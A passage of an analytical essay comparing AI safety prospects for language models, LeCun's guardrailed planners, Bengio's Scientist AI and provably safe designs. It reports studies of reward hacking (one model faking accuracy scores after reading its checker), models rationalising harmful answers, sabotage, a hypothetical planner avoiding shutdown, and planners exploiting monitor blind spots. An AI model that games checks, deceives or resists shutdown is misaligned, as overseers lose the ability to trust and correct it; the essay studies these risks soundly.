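Events since then support parts of both positions. Ruthenis expected that language models would not do "anything really interesting", but in November 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, developers had changed the training method by adding much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models have cheated on tasks or attacked another company's servers. Ability and danger rose together, as he predicted, but in systems that researchers can study. Today's models therefore provide useful evidence about how reward changes a system trained to imitate people, but much less about a system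 that never imitated anyone.

### Whether more reinforcement learning has brought more cheating

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models practical computer tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to train a small predictive program and report how accurate it was. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the program, and submitted invented scores with an empty file.

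R1-Zero took shortcuts like this in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two share an architecture and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Thaman cautions that their later training differed in other ways too. Heavy cheating isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training also included it, never cheated on the standard tasks and cheated in under 2% of harder ones.

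Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a more controlled test on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible problems, but only slightly on two other tests. This is evidence about flawed rewards, and does not show that reinforcement learning with a sound reward would increase cheating.

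They also tried first teaching the model a set of rules, including one against gaming tests, but it still learned to cheat. In a second experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models with rules learned this more slowly than the original model but ended up giving harmful answers about as often, so the reward largely determined their behaviour. Before 92% of those answers, they reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

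Models that learn to cheat on one kind of task can also cheat on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding model learned to exploit one set of puzzles, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning, and its cheating rate on a different test rose from 4% to 41%. Other models changed less. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also summarised by Thaman, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to deceive and sabotage in some tests. That is closer to a change of motives, although certain countermeasures reduced the behaviour.

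A human-like starting point can still help developers limit bad behavior during later training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty reached a cheating rate of 49.8%. A strong general KL penalty reduced the cheating but lost most of the accuracy gain. A penalty on outputs that the model's original default persona would rarely produce suppressed the cheating and kept the gain. This supports Byrnes's contrast in one respect, because a system that had learned only from reward would have no well-behaved earlier persona on which to base such a penalty.

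### Why human kindness doesn't come free

Humans look like a counterexample to Byrnes, because on his own account their brains learn from reward, yet most people care about others. He replies that evolution built caring into the reward. In the revised introduction, he places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus of rodents that drive parenting and sociability, and others that drive aggression. Byrnes adds that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games through planning and reward, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

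Byrnes also attributes sociopathy mostly to weak social rewards, in a comment under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). If he is right, neither high intelligence nor growing up among other people is enough to make someone care about others, since sociopaths can have both. Many evolutionary psychologists disagree with him about how much of the cortex is innate, but on either view human kindness depends on something that evolution supplied and an AI would lack.

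Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give a simple demonstration. One small reinforcement learning agent had food, and its partner could eat only if the first agent passed some over. Each agent was either fed or hungry. The first agent learned to keep a quantity called its drive, $D$, as low as possible. Its own state contributed about 0.05 when it was fed and 3.00 when it was hungry. In some versions the partner's state counted too, at half weight:

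$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Agents that shared their partner's drive learned to pass it food, while agents that could see their partner's hunger but didn't share its drive hardly ever did. An agent that passed food while fed took a 10% risk of going hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29, but with the shared drive it gained about 1.47 from feeding a hungry partner. In a larger world, where the agent had to infer hunger from its partner's expressions, the pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed and for more than 2,000 when it shared the drive.

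This is a small version of Ahmed's queue, but it isn't a hard test. Yoshida and Man had already worked out that an agent with only its own drive would always do best by eating, so the result follows from the reward.

It does suggest that programmers could write concern for others into a reward. Byrnes guesses that the human version would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky partly because programmers could choose an AI's social drives directly, whereas those of humans arose by natural selection. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers two such drives. Sympathy Reward makes an agent feel good when its friends do, and Approval Reward makes it want its friends to think well of it.

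Byrnes has not found a version he trusts. An AI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. It might also extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or leave people out. A desire for approval could counter the first danger, since it leads people to respect each other's wishes and take pride in their honesty. But human honesty may depend on at least a slim chance of being found out, and a superintelligence might face none. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that almost nobody studies what a reward should contain, as opposed to how a system learns from it. This lack of research also affects the objectives LeCun wants to give his planners.

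### Starting a new system from a language model

Developers might avoid writing human motives from scratch by using a language model. Greenblatt, who expects such hybrids, writes in a comment under *Foom & Doom 2* that many of today's alignment methods would carry over. How much the language model helps depends on how the new system uses it. If the system only looks up facts in the model, it gains knowledge of people but not their motives. If it starts with the model's behaviour and then learns from reward, it begins with both, but the experiments on cheating show how a badly chosen reward could then change it.

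Researchers could use small agents to test how long such motives last. They would put the agents in a world where helping others usually earns reward, and train three groups to the same level of skill. One group would learn from reward alone. Another would first imitate agents that help each other, and the third would be rewarded partly for a partner's welfare. Occasionally, an agent would meet a partner in need when helping would reduce the agent's own reward and nobody could see the help or return it. The researchers would also reward agents for reporting whether the partner needed help, to avoid mistaking a failure to notice the need for indifference to it.

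Byrnes would expect the reward-only agents to stop helping in those moments, however often they had cooperated before. If they kept helping after long training, his claim that motives don't come from experience would look weaker. For the agents that began by imitating, researchers could plot how often they helped against the amount of reinforcement learning. The optimists' view would gain support if the rate levelled off well above zero, particularly if it levelled off higher in more capable agents. A continued fall would suggest that a human-like start only delays the problem.

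## Planning systems with safety limits built in

LeCun would rather write down an AI's goals than hope that training produces good ones. He also wants to use very little reinforcement learning. His systems would predict the results of possible actions and choose among them using an explicit objective that includes safety limits called guardrails. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) claimed that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

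### The parts and the planning rule

The design comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its main parts are:

- Perception, which turns camera images and other input into a list of numbers that describes the current state of the world.
- The world model, which predicts the state that would follow a given action. LeCun favours JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which ignores details such as individual pixels.
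- The cost module, which scores each state, with lower scores being better. The designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, and it never learns. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
- The actor, which searches for actions with a low total cost.
- The configurator, which adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

When a robot has to clear a table, the actor proposes a sequence of movements, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up their scores. The actor then revises the sequence until it can't find one with a lower total. The robot carries out the first movement or two, observes the table again and makes a new plan. Engineers have controlled machines in roughly this way since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. LeCun points out that his version differs because it learns the world model and the cost,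 so the older method's safety record is only partly relevant.

With strict limits, the planning rule is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\quad g_j(s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } t \text{ and } j$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted state, $f$ is the world model and $C$ is the cost. Each $g_j$ is a limit. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre away from people, $g$ could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person. The planner rejects any plan that breaks a limit at any step, however low its cost.

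LeCun's guardrails are weaker than this. The planner adds them to the cost of the task as penalties, so a large enough gain can outweigh them. Suppose a robot's planner counts one point for each second a task takes and 15 points for passing too close to a person. If a detour around the person adds 20 seconds, the robot will pass too close. A bigger penalty would prevent this, but a task with more at stake could still outweigh it. Strict limits avoid this problem, but nearly every action has some tiny chance of causing harm. A robot that had to rule out every possible violation could hardly move, so its designers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

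In the 2022 paper's design, the configurator can also set the weight of each intrinsic cost, so even a guardrail that nobody can alter would have no effect if the configurator gave it a weight of zero. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments could make guardrails hard to control, and he calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design.

Planning every movement is slow, so the system would also learn habits. It would train a small network to copy the actions that planning had produced, and then act on that network's output without using the world model or the cost module. Those actions would probably be safe if the plans were, but no guardrail would check them, which is the same weakness that LeCun criticises in language models.

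### Why LeCun considers language models uncontrollable

Because a language model gives every possible token some probability, training can make a dangerous answer very unlikely but doesn't forbid it. LeCun adds that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

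With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 500 tokens would be correct less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that later tokens never repair an earlier mistake. This part of LeCun's case is weaker now that reasoning models notice and correct errors and can check their work with other software. Without these abilities, Claude could hardly have helped to produce 17 million lines of correct proof.

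LeCun has also softened the view he gave in the lecture, that nobody could make language models non-toxic without a major redesign. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can tune them not to give dangerous answers (iNews24, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026). During the same visit, he raised a more durable objection, that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

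Developers can also limit a language model by having separate software block certain commands. But a planner has to predict the results of an action before it acts, so a guardrail can reject an action that looks harmless but would have harmful results. Designers could also add a limit without retraining the whole system, as long as the system already represented whatever the limit was about.

LeCun's explanation of recent accidents raises a problem for his own design. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models on badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain AI agents) and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the developers failed to foresee what their instructions permitted, and people who write objectives and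 guardrails for a planner could make the same mistake.

### What world-model planners can do so far

The best-known system of this kind comes from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The model correctly named the movement in a short clip 77.3% of the time. When asked to predict what a person in a kitchen would do next, it had the right answer among its five best guesses about 40% of the time.

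The researchers then trained a version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, using less than 62 hours of robot video. They gave it pictures of the desired result, and it planned how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up objects and put them down, without further training in either. The small amount of robot data supports LeCun's claim that watching the world teaches a system much of what it needs for planning, though moving an object across a table takes only a short plan.

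A model that predicts the next few steps well can still fail to find a good long plan. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026), a hobby project, rebuilt LeWorldModel, the small JEPA model that Vakalis tested, and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The rebuilt model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines, and its plans could bring Mario to within two to five pixels of nearby targets. But when Bai moved the target further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle.

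LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing JEPA models for industry but has few public results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that in May, papers by researchers close to LeCun supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current models remain brittle.

These results measure ability and don't test guardrails. Meta's robot arms and Bai's Mario were both given a target picture to match, so their success rates don't measure how often a guardrail would stop a dangerous plan. Vakalis's experiment on the original LeWorldModel is more relevant, because a guardrail that limits a robot's speed has to read the speed from the predicted state, and her probe failed to do that. A more complex guardrail might have been able to read it.

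### What a guardrail can recognise

A limit on distance is fairly easy to write, because engineers can measure distance and train a network to estimate it. Many limits that a general agent would need are harder to write. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun gives two examples: the AI should obey humans, and it should not obey them if that would hurt other humans, "within limits". The second rule requires somebody to decide what "within limits" means, and the system needs a way to tell from a list of numbers whether a person will be hurt, including by a lie or a bad investment.

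The designers would probably train a network to recognise harm and then freeze it. The rest of the system would keep learning, and could encounter situations or produce plans unlike anything in the frozen network's training data. If the perception module also kept learning, the meaning of its outputs could change, and the frozen network would misclassify them.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) focuses on the intrinsic cost. He accepts that the design might lead to AI that is controllable and kind, but only if researchers first solve a hard technical problem about what that cost should contain. LeCun suggests, for example, making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A capable planner could satisfy that drive by making people happy, but making them look happy to its cameras might be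 easier.

LeCun responds to such fears by arguing that a desire to dominate has to be hard-wired, as it is in chimpanzees but, he says, not in orangutans. But a planner without that desire might still resist people. If its objective heavily penalizes an unfinished task, and it predicts that being switched off would leave the task unfinished, then avoiding shutdown lowers the total penalty. The designers would also need a guardrail against this, one that covers indirect methods such as persuading the operator to go home.

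*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the design, including a separate controller for altruism. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but points out that the usual methods for language models are not provably safe either.

### When the world model is wrong

A guardrail checks predicted states, so it cannot stop a harm that the world model fails to predict. The model also feeds each prediction into the next, so errors can accumulate. LeCun uses a formula for this kind of error to argue against language models, and the same formula applies to his planner. If the world model had a 1% chance per step of missing something important, and never recovered, a 100-step prediction would be sound only 37% of the time.

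As before, the calculation is too pessimistic because the planner can correct itself. It observes the world again after every action or two and makes a new plan. Replanning works well if the robot drifts slightly off course, but it cannot undo an irreversible action. The 2024 lecture lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems, in particular how to prevent bad plans in situations the model represents poorly.

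For long tasks, LeCun would have the system plan at several levels, each with its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, while lower levels work out how to leave the building and hail a taxi. The top level leaves out most details, so it can't detect that the taxi will hit a cyclist. The lower levels plan only a short way ahead, so they could miss a harm that builds up over months. Designers would have to put each limit at a level that can detect the harm it is meant to prevent.

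### How a planner finds the mistakes

The more thoroughly a system searches for plans, the more of a guardrail's mistakes it finds, just as it finds more of a judge's mistakes. A dangerous shortcut that the guardrail fails to recognise may score very well.

Suppose 1,000 unsafe plans score higher than every safe plan, and the check misses 0.1% of unsafe plans, independently of one another. The planner will choose an unsafe plan if the check misses even one of them, which has a probability of

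$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

A check that is 99.9% reliable would therefore fail more often than not. The result depends heavily on how many tempting unsafe plans the planner finds:

| Unsafe plans that outscore every safe one | Chance that the planner chooses one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

To bring the risk down to 1% with 1,000 such plans, the check could miss only about one in 100,000.

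Real mistakes are not independent. If all 1,000 plans were variations on one trick, the check might catch them all or miss them all, and the risk would be closer to 0.1%. But the risk from LeCun's planner could also be higher than the calculation suggests. He wants every part to be differentiable, which would let the actor calculate how a small change to a plan would alter its cost. The actor could then adjust a plan until the guardrail's penalty disappears, either because the plan has become safe or because the guardrail no longer detects the danger.

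A second check that also missed 0.1% would reduce the 63% to about 0.1%, provided the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. But two checks that rely on the same world model would share its errors. Designers could also penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, though this would make the system less inventive.

Researchers could use a simulator to measure how much a planner exploits flaws in its guardrails. They would make the quickest route to a goal pass dangerously close to a person, let the planner compare 10 plans, then 100, then 10,000, and count the actual violations each time. If violations rose with the number of plans compared, the planner would be exploiting the flaws.

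### LeCun's comparison with jet engines

In the 2024 interview, LeCun says there will be no mathematical proof of safety. He says AI systems will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and engineers will then correct it. He compares this to jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement without any general principle of engine safety. He thinks the idea that one slight mistake could kill everyone is ridiculous.

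That is a reasonable account of how engineers make most machines safe, and it probably applies to warehouse robots with limits on speed and force. For more capable planners, it relies on early failures being small enough to survive and visible enough to fix, and on engineers having time to fix them before the next big rise in ability. LeCun expects these conditions to hold. He says the arrival of superintelligence is "not going to be an event", and that systems as clever as a cat will come long before any that match people.

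If each new version of a planner found ten times as many unsafe plans that scored well, engineers would have to cut the guardrails' miss rate tenfold each time to keep the risk the same. They might manage that over decades. In the interview, LeCun thought the necessary advances would take at least ten years and probably much longer, but Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he is optimistic that human-level AI could arrive in five to ten years. That would give engineers much less time than they had to make jet engines safe.

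His other safeguard is that well-behaved AI systems would police any that went rogue. This works only if no system gets far ahead of the rest. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly, noting that others reproduced AlphaGo within three months. A three-month delay might leave the defending systems close enough behind to help if the rise to superintelligence took two years, the upper end of Byrnes's range, but if it took a few weeks, other developers would still be copying the method when the defenders were needed.

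## Designs meant to be transparent, non-agentic or provably safe

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that has no goals, unlike LeCun's planner, which would pursue goals within limits. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this design Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are, much as a weather model forecasts rain without preferring any kind of weather. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is working on it.

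### How Scientist AI would learn

The system would train on about the same raw text as a language model, but software would first relabel it. If someone claimed on a web page that the Earth is flat, the system would receive the statement "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", with the author and date where known. Only a small share of statements, such as checked proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements, would count as established facts.

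The system then has to explain why people wrote what they did and estimate each time whether the claim is true. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that even if a great many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the system could explain this better by inferring that they belong to a group with a false belief. While a language model learns what such people would write next, Scientist AI is supposed to learn what is probably true, so that users can ask about that directly.

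It would weigh competing theories by Bayes' rule, with a preference for short ones:

$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;2^{-\ell}\times P(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Bengio and his co-authors use this preference for shorter theories to answer the worry that a theory might fit the data and also contain a hidden agenda. If the agenda took ten extra bits to describe, the theory would start out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without it. The argument is fair for theories, but no computer can do the full calculation, so a neural network has to approximate it, and the formula doesn't rule out a hidden agenda in that network.

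Scientist AI would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. According to the 2025 paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. According to the podcast's summary of the interview, it could still use transformers and most current training techniques, so it would be a new paradigm that doesn't need a new architecture.

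### What the 2026 safety case proves

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety check, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. Their main result is

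$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C\times R$$

$R$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%.

The inequality takes only a few lines to prove, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $C$ to be small because training would never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. For instance, a forecast of a bank run might cause one, but the predictor would get no credit for being right. Training would use a fixed set of data, and developers could not choose between versions based on their performance after release.

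They expect a small $R$ because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all of them is

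$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the assumption matters a great deal, because a single false belief, such as that constant flattery does lonely people no harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors held that belief, $R$ would be about 1%.

Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ for a real system, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers could refute the claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. The guarantee also depends on the data, because an honest predictor can't warn of a danger for which it has no evidence.

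LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as "not an absolute guarantee", and the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling the training text must achieve but give no finished method for doing it. None of the papers on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI, so the evidence for the design is still almost entirely theoretical. LawZero plans to train small models on relabelled text and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size.

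### Using the predictor to check other agents

Scientist AI could be useful even if companies keep building agents, because it could check each action before the agent takes it. In the 2025 version, the predictor considers several plausible readings of the safety rules and blocks an action if the chance of breaking any of them is too high. The 2026 version compares the estimated chance of harm if the system releases an answer, $p_1$, with the chance if it withholds the answer, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if

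$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;\ge\;\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit chosen by people. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 scores about 0.69.

A limit of this kind can let through many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and each of 1,000 answers raises the odds of the same disaster by 1%. Each scores about 0.01 and passes, but together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest dividing an overall risk allowance among the answers, but leave the details to later work. Their rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for a system controlling an aircraft.

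The 2025 paper adds that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. That makes the idea expensive. According to the summary, a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026. LawZero could adapt an existing language model much more cheaply, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

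### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out that action and adding the result to the next query. Bengio and colleagues conceded this in 2025 and said that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical checks.

Bengio now wants to build such an agent himself, because companies want agents. The program would use the predictor to estimate the probability that an action both achieves the user's goal and is safe, then choose an action with a high probability. A program that compares enough actions will find some that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, which is also a weakness of LeCun's planner.

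Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor would also estimate how much to trust each of its answers, so the program could reject an action when confidence was low. The same model would both propose and judge actions, so a clever agent could not outwit a weaker judge. But a model that checks its own proposals will tend to miss the same dangers when judging them as when making them. The 2026 theorem also does not cover these agents.

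Companies have a strong commercial incentive to build agents. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". A system without goals could still be valuable in science, for example by picking out the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories and leaving people to carry them out. But a company that wants its software written or its accounts done will pay more for a system that does the whole job.

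### What guaranteed safe AI would guarantee

Another family of designs is meant to provide mathematical guarantees about what a system does, whatever its inner workings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three components: a world model, a safety specification that states what must or must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that world model.

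An insulin pump is a simple example, given here in round numbers. The specification is that the patient's blood sugar must never fall below 4 units. The world model says that one dose lowers it by between 1 and 3 units. If the current reading is 10, the pump can safely give two doses, because even the largest total drop, 6 units, leaves the patient at 4. This proof covers every patient the model describes, but if the model leaves out exercise, the proof doesn't cover someone who goes for a long run, which also lowers blood sugar.

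Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be cautious where possible, by allowing for more than is likely to happen. This caution would make an insulin pump give too little insulin to a patient whose blood sugar falls by only 1 unit per dose. The pump's specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never gave any insulin would satisfy it.

A guarantee can take several forms, some weaker than a strict proof. A typical one would state that in every world model $m$ under consideration, the chance of breaking the specification is at most $\varepsilon$:

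$$P_m(\text{violation})\le\varepsilon$$

If there is a chance $\delta$ that none of those models is accurate enough, the real chance of a violation could be as high as roughly $\varepsilon+\delta$. Suppose the proof limits the risk to one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the models omit something important. The overall limit is then about 2%, and a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly lower it.

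Some of these plans are very ambitious. According to CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Dalrymple proposed in 2022 that future language models write a detailed simulation of the world. People would add safety rules, and developers would train an AI in the simulation and prove that it never broke the rules. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested chips that run only programs with a proof of safety attached. The chapter describes all such plans as far from complete, though most of the work it cites dates from 2022 and 2023.

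### Whether proofs are still the hard part

Since then, AI has become extremely good at writing proofs. A method that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could also verify a lot of software, which largely answers the old objection that proving systems safe would take too much expert labour.

It may still be very hard to prove what a neural network with billions of parameters will do, because its behaviour need not follow any compact rule. Developers could partly avoid this problem by having AI write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is safe. This approach suits pumps, chips and encryption software, but it is less clear that anyone could write a general agent this way.

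For those simpler systems, the main difficulty is now getting the specification and the world model right. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world or that the conclusion is what people wanted. Nobody has stated "this agent will not seriously harm people" as precisely as mathematicians state a conjecture. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm able to withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

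AI could help write specifications and world models too, and researchers could test the models against historical records. But those records contain few disasters and no examples of an AI far smarter than people. A model could fit all the records and still fail when such an AI did something new. And if the AI that wrote the model left out a danger, by mistake or on purpose, every proof based on that model could pass the checker anyway.

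Guaranteed safety looks achievable for narrow systems that operate in well-understood environments. Such systems could reduce the risk from other AI, since a rogue agent would find it harder to break into software with proven defences. Guaranteeing the safety of a general agent would require a model of nearly everything the agent might affect, including people, and no current method comes close to providing one.

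### Transformers built to be readable

Developers could also make a model easier to understand by changing how they train it. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others, so researchers struggle to isolate the part that does a particular job. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the connections to be zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

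They then pruned a model for each of a set of simple tasks, leaving the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. One task was to decide whether a piece of Python code should end with a single or double quotation mark. Its circuit needed only two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, the other distinguished single from double, and the attention head copied the answer to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

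However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because GPUs are designed to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Larger budgets and better methods have recently increased effective compute about 11.6-fold a year, so a developer that switched without spending more would fall roughly two to three years behind. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections while keeping them readable.

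It might take less compute to train a small sparse model to imitate part of an ordinary one and study that instead. Gao and colleagues report early results from this approach. Researchers would have to check that the sparse copy works the same way as the original, not just that it gives the same answers.

Scientist AI is meant to be readable in another way, by giving its reasons as statements in ordinary language, each with a probability. Training would penalise the system if a chain of reasons didn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities would then be inconsistent. Even so, Bengio and colleagues expect that the network's quick, intuitive estimates will often remain hard to interpret, much as an expert may judge something correctly without being able to explain how. Users could ask for increasingly detailed reasons, but these could not reveal anything the network couldn't express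 in words.

Both approaches can still use a transformer, so developers who want more transparent AI don't have to wait for a new architecture. A new architecture also won't be transparent unless its developers design it to be and accept the trade-offs.

### Whether developers would choose the safer design

The optimists' argument about new designs has three premises:

1. AI that is safer than a language model of equal ability is possible.
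2. At least one such design would be competitive with the alternatives in ability and cost.
3. Developers would choose it.

If all three hold, a shift to a new kind of AI could lower the risk. These designs provide some evidence that AI can be made safer, mainly for narrow systems and for predictors that take no action. There is much less evidence that such AI would be competitive. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might even outperform current models, because a system that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that if that were true, companies would be investing more in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too preoccupied with keeping up with competitors to try a different approach.

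LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor in theory, but a business would still have to give up useful ways of improving its product. It could not train the predictor on customers' reactions or pick the version that sold best, since both would reward the system for the effects of its answers. It also could not use reinforcement learning to teach the predictor to get results in the world, although that kind of training has done much to make current agents useful.

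Even a fairly cheap design might not satisfy the third premise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a safer design costs a company $0.5 billion a year in extra compute and $2 billion a year in sales lost to rivals that don't use it. The design eliminates a 1% annual chance of an accident that would destroy the company, worth $100 billion, and do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else.

| | Yearly cost of the safer design | Expected yearly loss it prevents |
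|---|---|---|
| To the company, if rivals skip it | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| To the company, if all rivals adopt it | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| To everyone else | | $10 billion |

The company would choose the cheaper design even though the safer one is worth far more to the world. Most of the cost of the safer design comes from losing customers to rivals, so if every company had to use it, each would be better off with it. CeSIA notes that safe-by-design plans generally accept a high "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, and would need international cooperation.

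The third premise is more plausible for designs that developers can add to their existing products. Companies already use monitors to check their agents, so they could replace the current monitor with a more honest predictor without changing the agent. A company that had fallen behind might also gamble on a different design, because it would have less to lose. Bengio told Wiblin that this was plausible, though neither named a candidate.

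Making a safe design more competitive may also make its unsafe version more valuable. If Scientist AI did turn out to be more capable than language models, a reckless developer could take the predictor, remove the safety check and run it as an agent.

### Byrnes's charge that safety has become a label

Byrnes distrusts much of the research that promises safer replacements for language models. He considers work on a more powerful paradigm the most dangerous kind of AI research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that nearly everyone he can think of who is doing this work describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and "interpretability".

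He calls these researchers "generally sincere but mistaken", and fears they will convince colleagues and officials as they have convinced themselves. He thinks campaigns against AI make this easier because they concentrate on language models. A researcher trying to replace language models with something stronger can agree with the campaigners' criticisms and appear to be on their side.

Controllability is arguably a selling point as well as a term used in AI safety. A factory won't buy a robot that ignores instructions, and a regulator won't approve a medical system that nobody can correct. Researchers who advertise control may simply be responding to customers. Work that makes AI more obedient can make it both safer and more useful.

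This explains the labels, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes. Customers pay for control over the systems they can buy today, which mostly have neither the motive nor the ability to resist. Methods that make these systems obedient might fail on a more capable one, and could also speed up its development by making AI more useful.

To address his objection, researchers who claim that a design is safer could compare it with an equally capable language model. They would test both in a sealed environment where each could score better by getting around its controls. If the new design did so as often as the language model, its better performance on ordinary instructions would make it a better product but would not show that it was safer.

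## Who would make the breakthrough

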